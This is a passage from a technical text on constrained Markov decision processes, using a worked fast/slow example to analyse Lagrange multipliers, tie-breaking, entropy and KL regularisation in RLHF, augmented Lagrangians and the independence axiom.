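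$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \Delta(s,a),$$

where $V$ is any function on states and $\Delta$ is never negative and is zero for every state-action pair the policy uses. This is the Bellman equation rearranged, with $\Delta$ as the shortfall from the dynamic-programming proof.

These rewards form a cone, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another. To find its dimension, suppose the agent reaches every state and the policy uses $K$ state-action pairs. The designer can choose $|S|$ values of $V$ freely, and one non-negative value of $\Delta$ for each unused pair. The dimension is therefore

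$$|S| + \big(|S||A| - K\big) = |S||A| - (K - |S|),$$

and $K - |S|$ is the dimension of the smallest face that contains the policy's occupancy measure. The cone loses one dimension for each dimension of that face.

The fast/slow problem has four rewards to set. A policy's cone has four dimensions if the policy is at a corner of the square, three if it is on an edge, and two if it is in the interior. A reward well inside a corner policy's cone can change a little in any direction without changing the optimal policy. The constrained optimum lies on an edge, so its cone has no volume in the four-dimensional space of rewards. If the errors in the rewards are random and have a joint probability density, the chance that the reward stays in that cone is zero.

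Suppose the multiplier is exactly 2 and each of the four penalised rewards has an independent random error, uniform between 0 and 0.001. In state 1, the penalised reward for fast is 2 higher than for slow, so the errors are too small to change which action is better. In state 2 the two actions were tied, so the one with the larger error becomes optimal. The optimal policy is therefore "always fast", which exceeds the budget, half the time and "fast only in state 1" the other half. Averaged over many draws, the cost is 0.75. The errors do not average out to the constrained optimum, because the size of the budget does not affect which action becomes optimal.

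Noise breaks the tie at a given multiplier but doesn't remove it from the constrained problem. Suppose the original reward for going fast in state 2 is 2.003 instead of 2. The constrained optimum still goes fast there with probability 0.4, but the optimal multiplier is now 2.003, where the agent is again indifferent in state 2. A small change in the reward only moves the kink, so the tie does not depend on the round numbers in the example.

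Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. They break ties on purpose because their proof requires each penalised problem to have a clearly best policy. They add a small random amount to each reward and restrict the multiplier to a finite grid of values. With high probability, every penalised problem on the grid then has a single optimal policy, which is better than the alternatives by a margin they can calculate. Without the grid, this could not work for every multiplier, because the tie would reappear at the optimal multiplier for the changed rewards.

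Their algorithm still solves the constrained problem approximately. In each round it finds the best policy for the current multiplier, compares that policy's performance with the constraint, and adjusts the multiplier. It outputs an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. After a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, the mixture is within $\epsilon$ of the best constrained return and violates the constraint by at most $\epsilon$. For this to happen in the fast/slow problem, "always fast" must be the best policy in roughly 40% of rounds. Every round ends at a corner, and the mixture reaches the right proportion because the algorithm checks the constraint each time it changes the multiplier.

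### One price for many budgets

The optimal multiplier is also the rate at which the agent's maximum return increases with the budget. In the fast/slow problem, this rate is 4 for budgets below 0.5 and 2 for budgets between 0.5 and 1.

| Budget $B$ | Optimal prices | Constrained optimum $(p_1, p_2)$ | Prices at which it is uniquely optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 or more | $(0, 0)$ | above 4 |
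| Between 0 and 0.5 | 4 | $(2B, 0)$ | none |
| 0.5 | 2 to 4 | $(1, 0)$ | strictly between 2 and 4 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 2 | $(1, 2B-1)$ | none |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | $(1, 1)$ | 0 up to, but not including, 2 |

The penalised reward is therefore the same for every budget strictly between 0.5 and 1, so it cannot encode which budget applies. The optimal policy does depend on the budget, going fast in state 2 with probability 0.02 when the budget is 0.51 and with probability 0.98 when it is 0.99.

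With a budget of exactly 0.5, the dual function reaches its minimum of 2 at every multiplier from 2 to 4. Any multiplier strictly inside that range makes "fast only in state 1" the only optimum, so a designer who aims for 3 can miss by almost 1 in either direction without creating a tie. But an algorithm that raised the multiplier from zero and stopped as soon as the dual function stopped falling would stop at 2, where "always fast" is still tied with "fast only in state 1".

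Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that the pattern in the table holds generally for discounted problems. If an optimal policy for one set of limits is changed without introducing a new action in any state, the new policy is optimal for the limits that it meets exactly. (For inequality constraints, they also require the new policy to satisfy any limits that were not binding before.) With one constraint, an optimal policy can randomise between two actions in a single state. As the budget varies over the range of costs that these two actions can produce, only their probabilities have to change.

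The proof for equality constraints uses the formula for $r$ above. A new budget changes neither the rewards nor the transitions, so the old $V$, $\Delta$ and multiplier still satisfy the equation. The policy must also avoid every pair with a positive $\Delta$. The old policy did, and the changed policy does too because it uses no new pairs.

The restriction on new actions is necessary. In the fast/slow problem, the policy $(0.99, 0.41)$ is close to the constrained optimum $(1, 0.4)$ and has the same cost, 0.7. But its return is 2.39, because it sometimes goes slow in state 1, which the optimum never does. Zadorojniy and Shwartz also warn that optimal policies do not always vary continuously with a problem's parameters.

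In the example, however, the constrained optimum varies continuously with the budget. An error of 0.01 in the budget changes $p_2$ by 0.02. An error of 0.01 in the multiplier changes $p_2$ by 0.4 or 0.6, and so does an error a thousand times smaller. A designer who is unsure of both numbers is much safer specifying the budget than the multiplier.

### Changes in the model and the starting distribution

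The same comparison works for other small changes. Suppose a designer solves the problem with a budget of 0.7, and then one detail of the world changes. The designer could keep the old policy, with $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, or keep the old multiplier of 2 and let the agent maximise the penalised reward again.

| Change | New optimal $p_2$ | Overspend under the old policy | $p_2$ chosen at the old price |
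|---|---|---|---|
| Budget falls to 0.69 | 0.380 | 0.010 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Cost of fast in state 2 rises to 1.01 | 0.396 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Reward for fast in state 2 rises to 2.01 | 0.400 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of starts in state 1 rises to 51% | 0.388 | 0.006 | anything from 0 to 1 |

The old policy is slightly wrong in three of the four cases and still optimal in the fourth. The old multiplier preserves the tie in two cases and leads the agent to a deterministic policy in the other two.

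Older results show how far this stability extends. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, study small changes in transition probabilities and costs, partly because an adaptive agent must act on estimates of both. They also give conditions for the optimal value to be continuous in the discount factor. In the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, the optimal values and policies of discounted problems give those for long-run average cost. Tidball, Lombardi and colleagues (2000), in *Continuity of optimal values and solutions for control of Markov chains*, prove continuity in the discount factor for problems with several recurrent classes and show that some suboptimal policies are also robust.

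Stability can fail, however. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, give conditions for stability and also study "singular" problems, in which a small change makes both the optimal value and the optimal policy jump. For example, consider a variant of the fast/slow problem in which the budget is 0 and going fast in state 2 has no cost. The best policy is "fast only in state 2", with a return of 1. If going fast in state 2 instead has any cost $\epsilon > 0$, only "always slow" stays within the budget, and the return drops to 0.

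This variant causes trouble because no policy has any budget to spare. When the budget is 0.7, "always slow" uses none of it, so the agent can absorb a small rise in costs by going slow a little more often. Spare budget also limits how large the optimal multiplier can be. Sun and Pappas show that the sum of the optimal multipliers is at most the difference in value between the optimum and a policy with slack in every constraint, divided by that slack. In the fast/slow problem, this bound is $2.4/0.7 \approx 3.4$, and the true multiplier is 2. In the singular variant, the optimal multiplier is at least $2/\epsilon$, which grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

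Slack also affects how much data an agent needs when it has to learn the transition probabilities. If the agent may exceed the constraint by a small $\epsilon$, Vaswani and colleagues show that it needs about as many samples as it would without a constraint, and this number is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2$. If it may not exceed the constraint at all, the number grows to about $1/(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\epsilon^2$, where $\zeta$ is the largest slack any policy can achieve. They prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\zeta = 1$, the strict requirement multiplies the number of samples by about 100.

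In the fast/slow problem, the optimal multiplier also depends on the starting distribution. Let a share $q$ of runs begin in state 1. When $q$ is below 0.7, the optimal policy always goes fast in state 1 and goes fast in state 2 with probability $(0.7 - q)/(1 - q)$, and the optimal multiplier stays at 2. When $q$ is above 0.7, the agent must sometimes go slow even in state 1, and the multiplier jumps to 4.

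Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, bound the best return for a new starting distribution without solving the problem again. Their most accurate bound uses the old price $\lambda^*$ and the best penalised return $W(s)$ from each state at that price. For a new starting distribution $\beta$, the best return is at most

$$\sum_s \beta(s)\,W(s) + \lambda^* B.$$

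This works because the starting distribution appears only in the objective of the dual linear program, so the old dual solution still satisfies all the dual constraints. Any such solution gives an upper bound. In the fast/slow problem, $W$ is 2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so the bound is $2q + 1.4$, which is exact for every $q$ up to 0.7. If all runs start in state 1 ($q = 1$), the bound is 3.4 and the true value is 2.8. The same formula with a different $B$ bounds the effect of changing the budget.

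Tercan and Ozay tested this on 100 random constrained MDPs with 100 states each. Even for the starting distributions furthest from the original one, the median bound was only 0.3% above the true optimum. Two other bounds did worse, at 9% and 61%. One of these uses the fact that the best return is concave in the starting distribution. Pooling the budget over different starts helps because the agent can use it where it earns most. In the fast/slow problem with a budget of 0.7, the agent earns 2.8 if it always starts in state 1 and 1.4 if it always starts in state 2, which averages 2.1. If it starts in each state half the time and shares the budget between them, it earns 2.4.

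These bounds concern the best achievable return, and an old policy may not achieve it or even stay within the budget. Tercan and Ozay show this with a simulated pendulum that an agent must balance upright, with limits on the energy it uses and the time the pendulum spends under water. They optimised one policy for starts near the upright position and evaluated it on 100 random starting distributions. It met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best return on only 33 of them. A policy optimised for uniformly distributed starts did so on 51.

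The first policy usually failed by using too much energy. When the pendulum starts upright, it seldom reaches the positions that need a strong push, so a policy can waste energy there and still have low average energy use. Such a policy often wastes energy when the pendulum starts in other positions.

### The price as an opponent

The rock, paper, scissors comparison in Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also explains the jump. Bob stands for an opponent who sets the multiplier on cost. If he plays rock 34% of the time and the others 33% each, Alice's only best reply is "always paper", which wins her 0.01 per game on average. Playing all three equally would win her 0 on average, only 0.01 less. As in the fast/slow problem, a small shift by the opponent hardly changes what Alice can win but completely changes her best reply.

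On the edge $p_1 = 1$, only $p_2 = 0.4$ guarantees the agent a score of 2.4 at every multiplier. After even a small deviation, the opponent can choose a multiplier that lowers the score. If $p_2$ is 0.41, a multiplier of 100 lowers it to 1.91. If $p_2$ is 0.39, a multiplier of zero lowers it to 2.39.

In a mixed equilibrium, each side's choice must keep the other side indifferent, so it depends on the other side's payoffs. This is why the price contains so little information about the policy. If the reward for going fast in state 2 rises from 2 to 2.2, the equilibrium price rises to 2.2 and the agent's probability stays at 0.4. If the budget rises from 0.7 to 0.8 instead, the price stays at 2 and the probability rises to 0.6.

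The opponent must also be able to set a large enough multiplier. If it can choose any multiplier from 0 to a cap $U$, the lowest score it can force on a policy is the policy's return minus $U$ times any constraint violation. With a cap of 4, this lowest score is $2 + p_2$ for $p_2$ up to 0.4 and $2.8 - p_2$ beyond that, so 0.4 is the only best choice. With a cap of exactly 2, every $p_2$ from 0.4 to 1 guarantees 2.4, so violating the constraint no longer lowers the guaranteed score. Vaswani and colleagues likewise require the cap in their algorithm to be strictly higher than the optimal multiplier. With the cap of 4, the lowest score has a single peak partway along an edge. No scalar Markov reward can produce such a peak, because its return is linear in the occupancy measure.

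## Objectives that make the randomised policy the only optimum

The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so its maximisers form a face of the polytope. A strictly concave objective has a single maximiser, which can lie anywhere in the polytope, including partway along an edge. Strictly concave means that the value at the midpoint of any two different points is higher than the average of their values. If two occupancy measures both maximised such an objective, their midpoint would also lie in the polytope and have a higher value, so neither would be a maximiser.

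Maximising such an objective is not the same as maximising a scalar Markov reward. Near any one policy, a smooth objective behaves like a reward whose value for each state-action pair is the objective's derivative with respect to that pair's entry in the occupancy measure. This reward is fixed if the objective is linear, but changes with the agent's policy if the objective is strictly concave.

### Entropy regularisation

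The best-known concave term is entropy. The entropy of the action probabilities in a state is $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds this quantity at every step, multiplied by a temperature $\tau > 0$. The objective becomes

$$J_\tau(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a) - \tau\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\big].$$

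Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe the optimal policy with "soft" Bellman equations, in which a smooth function replaces the maximum over actions:

$$V(s) = \tau\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

Set $\pi_\tau(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau}$. The first equation ensures that these probabilities add up to 1. To show that $\pi_\tau$ is the only optimum, multiply each flow equation by $V$ and add them up, as in the dynamic-programming proof of the face theorem. Since $Q - V = \tau\log\pi_\tau$, the result is

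$$\sum_s d_0(s)V(s) - J_\tau(\pi) = \tau\sum_s m^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\tau(a\mid s)},$$

where $m^\pi(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to $s$. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. An optimal policy must therefore agree with $\pi_\tau$ in every state it reaches. Without entropy, the corresponding identity gave zero for every mixture of tied actions.

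Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same conclusion by a geometric argument. They give a two-state example in which the regularising penalty is not convex in the action probabilities. But the penalty is strictly convex in the occupancy measure, provided the agent reaches every state, so the regularised problem has only one solution.

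Any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability is now uniquely optimal for the reward $r(s,a) = \tau\log\pi(a\mid s)$. With this reward, $V = 0$ solves the soft Bellman equations because the probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ add up to 1, and the formula for $\pi_\tau$ gives back $\pi$. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that $\tau\log\pi$ is also the derivative of the entropy penalty with respect to the occupancy measure, so the reward cancels this derivative exactly at $\pi$. Belomestny and colleagues prove that every other reward that makes $\pi$ optimal differs from this one by a term $f(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)f(s')$, for some function $f$ on states.

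This doesn't contradict the face theorem, because the agent maximises the reward plus the entropy bonus. For a policy that goes fast in state 2 with probability 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 gives rewards of about $-0.092$ for fast and $-0.051$ for slow. An agent that maximised these rewards alone would always go slow there.

The constrained optimum in the fast/slow problem never goes slow in state 1, so it does not have full support, and entropy regularisation can only approach it. Other concave terms can make it the exact optimum. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the link between rewards and policies to any strongly convex, differentiable penalty. For example, if we subtract 0.05 times the sum of the agent's squared action probabilities from its reward and use a multiplier of 2.02, the unique optimum is exactly $p_1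 = 1$, $p_2 = 0.4$.

### Choosing the temperature

With a multiplier $\lambda$, the entropy-regularised optimum of the fast/slow problem is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4-\lambda)/\tau}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

To get $p_2 = 0.4$, the designer needs $(2-\lambda)/\tau = \log(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.405$. At a temperature of $\tau = 0.1$, this gives a multiplier $\lambda$ of about 2.04, and $p_1$ is within a few billionths of 1. The derivative of $p_2$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-p_2(1-p_2)/\tau = -2.4$, so an error of 0.01 in $\lambda$ moves $p_2$ by about 0.024. Without the entropy term, the same error can move $p_2$ from 0.4 to 0 or 1.

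The next table sets the multiplier at each temperature so that the policy spends exactly the budget of 0.7, then changes it by 0.01.

| $\tau$ | Multiplier | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Return | $p_2$ if multiplier is 0.01 lower | $p_2$ if 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.946 | 0.886 | 0.514 | 2.286 | 0.516 | 0.511 |
| 0.1 | 2.041 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 2.400 | 0.424 | 0.376 |
| 0.01 | 2.004 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 2.400 | 0.644 | 0.197 |
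| 0.001 | 2.0004 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 2.400 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

A high temperature makes the policy insensitive to errors but reduces return somewhat. At a very low temperature, any error of realistic size still makes the policy jump.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, find the same trade-off for agents with several rewards. They study linear scalarisation, which combines the rewards into a weighted sum, and prove that the set of returns that stationary policies can achieve is convex. Every Pareto-optimal combination of returns, meaning one where no return can rise without another falling, therefore maximises some weighted sum. Many researchers had believed that the set was irregular and that linear scalarisation therefore missed good compromises.

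But most of these combinations need a stochastic policy, so the weights lead to the same ties and jumps as the multiplier. Adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities makes the best combination unique and continuous in the weights. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, stronger concave terms made learning faster and steadier, but the strongest of the four lowered final performance.

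Making the temperature very small does not recover the constrained optimum if the multiplier stays at 2. Fast and slow are then equally good in state 2, so $p_2$ is 0.5 at every temperature, and the cost approaches 0.75 as the temperature falls. Müller and Cayci prove more generally that, as the temperature falls with the reward fixed, the policy approaches the tied policy with the smallest KL divergence from a reference policy, which for plain entropy is the uniform one. The error relative to this limit shrinks exponentially in $1/\tau$. In the example, $p_1$ differs from 1 by about $e^{-2/\tau}$.

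To keep $p_2$ at 0.4 as the temperature changes, the designer must keep the multiplier near $2 + 0.405\tau$. The budget determines the small difference from 2. At a temperature of 0.1, budgets of 0.51 and 0.99 need multipliers of about 2.39 and 1.61, whereas without entropy the optimal multiplier is 2 for both.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models use a closely related objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the state is a prompt $x$, the action is a complete response $y$, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores the response. The training objective is

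$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training and $\beta$ plays the part of the temperature. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by setting the derivative for each response to zero. The probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes, the KL penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus the expected log-probability under the reference model. If the reference model is uniform, only the entropy bonus and a constant remain.

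The reference model also settles ties. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that outputs with equal reward keep their reference proportions. In the fast/slow problem with a multiplier of 2, a reference policy that goes fast 90% of the time gives $p_2 = 0.9$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the designer would need a multiplier of about 2.26 to bring $p_2$ down to 0.4. The tie disappears in both cases, but the reference policy does not depend on the budget, so the designer has to adjust the multiplier to meet it.

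Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF adds a second model to score harmfulness and limits the average score. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this limit as a relaxation that makes the problem feasible to solve. Individual responses can still exceed the limit, as with the budget in the fast/slow problem.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, work out the dual function for this problem:

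$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big] + \lambda B.$$

Its slope is the budget minus the expected cost, as before. Its curvature is the variance of the cost within a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$, so the kink has become a smooth bend. In the fast/slow problem at $\beta = 0.1$, the variance is 0.24 in state 2 and almost zero in state 1, so the curvature is $0.12/0.1 = 1.2$. An error of 0.01 in the multiplier therefore changes the expected cost by 0.012, matching the change of 0.024 in $p_2$.

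Because the expected cost never rises as the multiplier increases, Chittepu and colleagues can find the right multiplier by binary search on a small set of prompts. They leave the language model unchanged and use the penalised reward to choose among its responses, for example by best-of-$N$, which samples $N$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. They write that the multiplier's exact interpretation carries over to this method.

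The fast/slow problem is evidence against this. Best-of-$N$ uses only the order of the scores, not their size, so $p_2$ jumps again as the multiplier crosses 2. With a uniform reference policy and $N = 4$, $p_2$ is $1 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.94$ just below 2 and about 0.06 just above it. The interpretation is exact for a method that samples from the optimal distribution itself.

Even when the optimum is unique, a training algorithm may not settle on it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) notes that a single policy corresponds to the optimal multiplier, but that both are hard to find. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, trace part of the difficulty to the multiplier. The KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave in the policy, but the objective is still linear in the multiplier. Standard methods,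 which update the policy and the multiplier in turn, therefore generally guarantee only that the average over training converges.

Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with a game that is linear for both players, in which simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the solution. That game has no KL penalty, so it makes the warning plausible but does not prove that regularised training fails. As a remedy, they base each update on a prediction of the next gradient. They prove that the final policy then converges to the optimum if training can produce any distribution over responses, and to a neighbourhood of the optimum if the model has limited parameters.

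*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only counteracts the tendency of expected return to concentrate the policy on a few outcomes, and needs careful tuning to do so. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability, which also makes the reward depend on the current policy. The agent settles on probabilities proportional to the undivided rewards, so rewards of 2 for fast and 3 for slow would give $p_2 = 0.4$.

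### The augmented Lagrangian

Entropy favours randomness everywhere, whether or not the budget calls for it. The augmented Lagrangian instead adds a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation. Let $u = c\cdot\mu - B$ be the amount by which a policy overspends, and let $\rho > 0$ be the strength of the penalty. The objective is

$$A_\lambda(\mu) = r\cdot\mu - \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big[\max(0,\ \lambda+\rho u)^2 - \lambda^2\Big].$$

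When $\lambda + \rho u \ge 0$, this equals $r\cdot\mu - \lambda u - \tfrac{\rho}{2}u^2$, the usual penalised return with a quadratic term subtracted. The maximum in the formula stops the penalty from growing when a policy is far below its budget.

**Theorem.** At an optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, and for any $\rho > 0$, the maximisers of the augmented Lagrangian are exactly the constrained optima.

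To prove this, write $\phi(u)$ for the subtracted term, and compare it with the ordinary charge $\lambda^* u$. If $\lambda^*+\rho u \ge 0$, then $\phi(u) = \lambda^* u + \tfrac{\rho}{2}u^2$, which exceeds $\lambda^* u$ unless $u = 0$. If $\lambda^*+\rho u < 0$, then $\phi(u) = -\lambda^{*2}/2\rho$, while $\lambda^* u$ is at most $-\lambda^{*2}/\rho$. So $\phi(u) \ge \lambda^* u$ always, with equality only if $u = 0$, or if $\lambda^* = 0$ and $u \le 0$. Therefore

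$$A_{\lambda^*}(\mu) \;\le\; r\cdot\mu - \lambda^* u \;\le\; g(\lambda^*) = P,$$

where $P$ is the constrained optimal value. Every constrained optimum attains $P$, because strong duality showed that it maximises the penalised reward and that either $\lambda^* = 0$ or $u = 0$. Conversely, suppose a policy attains $P$. Both inequalities are then equalities, so the policy is within the budget and $\lambda^* u = 0$. Its return is therefore $P$, which makes it a constrained optimum.

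With several constraints, the same argument applies to each term. If the constrained optimum is unique, so is the maximiser. In the patrol task from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the augmented Lagrangian still has more than one maximiser, but they all solve the constrained problem.

On the edge $p_1 = 1$ of the fast/slow square, the overspend is $(p_2-0.4)/2$. With a multiplier of 2 and $\rho = 10$, the objective is $2.4 - 1.25(p_2-0.4)^2$, which has its only peak at 0.4. If the multiplier is wrong, the peak moves to

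$$p_2 = 0.4 + \frac{2(2-\lambda)}{\rho},$$

provided this lies between 0 and 1. An error of 0.01 in the multiplier therefore moves $p_2$ by 0.002 when $\rho$ is 10. Unlike entropy, the quadratic term introduces no bias when the multiplier is exactly right.

### A reward that follows the policy

The derivative of the augmented Lagrangian with respect to $\mu(s,a)$ is

$$r(s,a) - \max(0,\ \lambda+\rho u)\,c(s,a).$$

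Unlike in an ordinary penalised reward, the penalty per unit of cost here depends on how far the current policy exceeds the cost limit. The penalty is 2 at the constrained optimum, and fixing it at that value would restore the tie along the whole edge. The optimum is unique because the penalty rises as soon as the agent goes fast too often.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a pseudo-reward and points out that the Bellman equation does not apply directly, because it needs a fixed reward. In the example, with $\lambda = 2$ and $\rho = 10$, "always fast" exceeds the budget by 0.3, which raises the charge to 5. The best policy for that reward is "always slow", which drops the charge to 0 and makes "always fast" the best policy again. An agent that fully optimised each new reward would alternate between the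 two policies forever.

Michael Lu and co-authors therefore take small gradient steps on the policy, recomputing the pseudo-reward each time. Once the policy nearly maximises the augmented Lagrangian, the algorithm changes the multiplier by half of $\rho u$ and repeats. In the fast/slow problem, with exact maximisation, $\rho = 10$ and an initial multiplier of 0, the first four multipliers are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the corresponding values of $p_2$ are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45. The error halves each time, so the policy itself approaches the constrained optimum without averaging.

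Their general guarantee covers this final policy, or "last iterate". The algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the best constrained return, and exceeds no limit by more than $\epsilon$, after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, if round $k$ maximises its objective to within an error proportional to $1/k^2$. When the policy is a table of action probabilities, round $k$ takes about $k^2$ gradient evaluations. The total over $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds is therefore proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 64.

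This proof assumes every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Michael Lu and colleagues name the strong dependence on the smallest of these probabilities as a main limitation. They prove the same rate for log-linear policies, whose action probabilities come from a weighted sum of features, if the features can represent the required policies closely enough. Other methods have much better rates in the tabular case, some growing only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The new result is most useful for log-linear policies, where earlier guarantees needed more restrictive assumptions.

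### Convex MDPs

Entropy regularisation and the augmented Lagrangian both give what Zahavy and colleagues call a convex MDP, in which the agent minimises a convex function $f$ of its occupancy measure. Constrained MDPs are also convex MDPs, as are the problems of imitating an expert by matching its occupancy measure and exploring so as to visit all states evenly.

Zahavy and colleagues solve these problems with ordinary reinforcement learning by letting the reward change. A convex function is the highest of all the linear functions that lie below it, so they can write

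$$f(\mu) = \max_{z}\,\big[z\cdot\mu - f^*(z)\big],$$

where $f^*(z)$, the Fenchel conjugate of $f$, sets the height of each linear function. Minimising $f$ becomes a game. One player chooses a cost vector $z$, and the agent responds by maximising the reward $-z$. In one version, the first player always sets $z$ to the derivative of $f$ at the average of all occupancy measures so far. If both players learn well enough, the average occupancy measure converges to the optimum, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds.

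For the augmented Lagrangian with a multiplier of 2, this version penalises each unit of cost by more than 2 when the average cost is above 0.7 and by less than 2 when it is below. After the first few rounds, the agent chooses "fast only in state 1" when the average cost is above 0.7 and "always fast" when it is below. Each choice is deterministic, but their average settles at 60% of one policy and 40% of the other. The title *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* is therefore accurate only for a reward that depends on the agent's past behaviour. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a Lagrangian, applying the wider framework of general utilities to the safe RLHF problem.

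### The independence axiom

Decision theory gives another explanation of why a fixed reward cannot do this. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and ask which preferences agree with maximising expected reward. Four of their axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which hold exactly when the preferences rank distributions by the expected value of some utility function on histories. A fifth axiom, on how preferences change when the same step precedes two histories, makes that utility a sum of Markov rewards, possibly discounted.

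The relevant axiom here is independence. It requires that $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ exactly when

$$pX + (1-p)Z \quad\text{is at least as good as}\quad pY + (1-p)Z,$$

for every $Z$ and every probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Now suppose $X$ is at least as good as $Y$, and take $Z = X$. The left side is just $X$, so $X$ is at least as good as any mixture of $X$ and $Y$. A mixture can therefore never be strictly better than both of its components.

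A designer with a budget of 0.7 has such a preference, because the constrained optimum is strictly better than both policies it mixes, "fast only in state 1" and "always fast".

This argument does not use the fifth axiom, which fits the earlier finding that history-dependent rewards do not remove the tie. By contrast, Bowling and colleagues find that the exclusive-or task from Abel and colleagues violates the fifth axiom, and report that adding information to the state can fix the violation.

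Budgets also violate continuity, the axiom that some mixture of a better and a worse option must be exactly as good as an option between them. Any mixture of the constrained optimum with "always fast" exceeds the budget, so the designer ranks every such mixture below "fast only in state 1", even though the constrained optimum itself ranks above it. (The example of this in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* mistakenly treats a history that meets the constraint as infeasible.) Giving up continuity alone would not help, because it leads to rewards in strict order of priority, which already failed as a tie-breaking rule.

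To argue for keeping independence, Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who prefers an apple to a banana. This person must choose between two coin flips, one giving an apple or chocolate and the other a banana or chocolate. Chocolate is equally likely in both, so its presence seems to be no reason to switch to preferring the flip with the banana.

In the fast/slow problem, the argument is that a run's harm does not depend on what would have happened in other runs. If the designer considers "always fast" unacceptable by itself, it is odd to accept it because a coin toss selected it. An agent with the designer's preferences would want to toss again if the coin selected "always fast". If harms add up across runs, the designer should be able to say how much return a unit of harm is worth. A penalty then expresses the goal fully, and any tie is between policies that the designer values equally.

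The case for relaxing the axiom is strongest when the budget applies to a group. Suppose 1,000 vehicles share an allowance of 700 units of cost. The operator can assign "always fast" to 400 of them and "fast only in state 1" to the other 600, for an expected total of exactly 700. The operator is dividing a shared resource rather than gambling on one vehicle, and has good reason to prefer this division to giving every vehicle the same deterministic policy. Goals such as even exploration or matching an expert also concern the whole distribution of behaviour, so judging each history separately can't show whether they are met.

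The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because "outcome" means something different in each. If an outcome is the combined history of all 1,000 vehicles, the operator can satisfy independence with a utility that falls steeply once the total cost passes 700. But that utility is not a sum of separate rewards for each vehicle, since the harm from one more unit of cost depends on what the other vehicles have used. If the harm from a single run doesn't depend on other runs, the argument for independence is hard to resist, and the designer should specify a penalty for each unit of cost instead of a budget. When vehicles share an allowance, a fixed reward for each vehicle ignores their total cost, which the budget is meant to limit.

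## What learning experiments show

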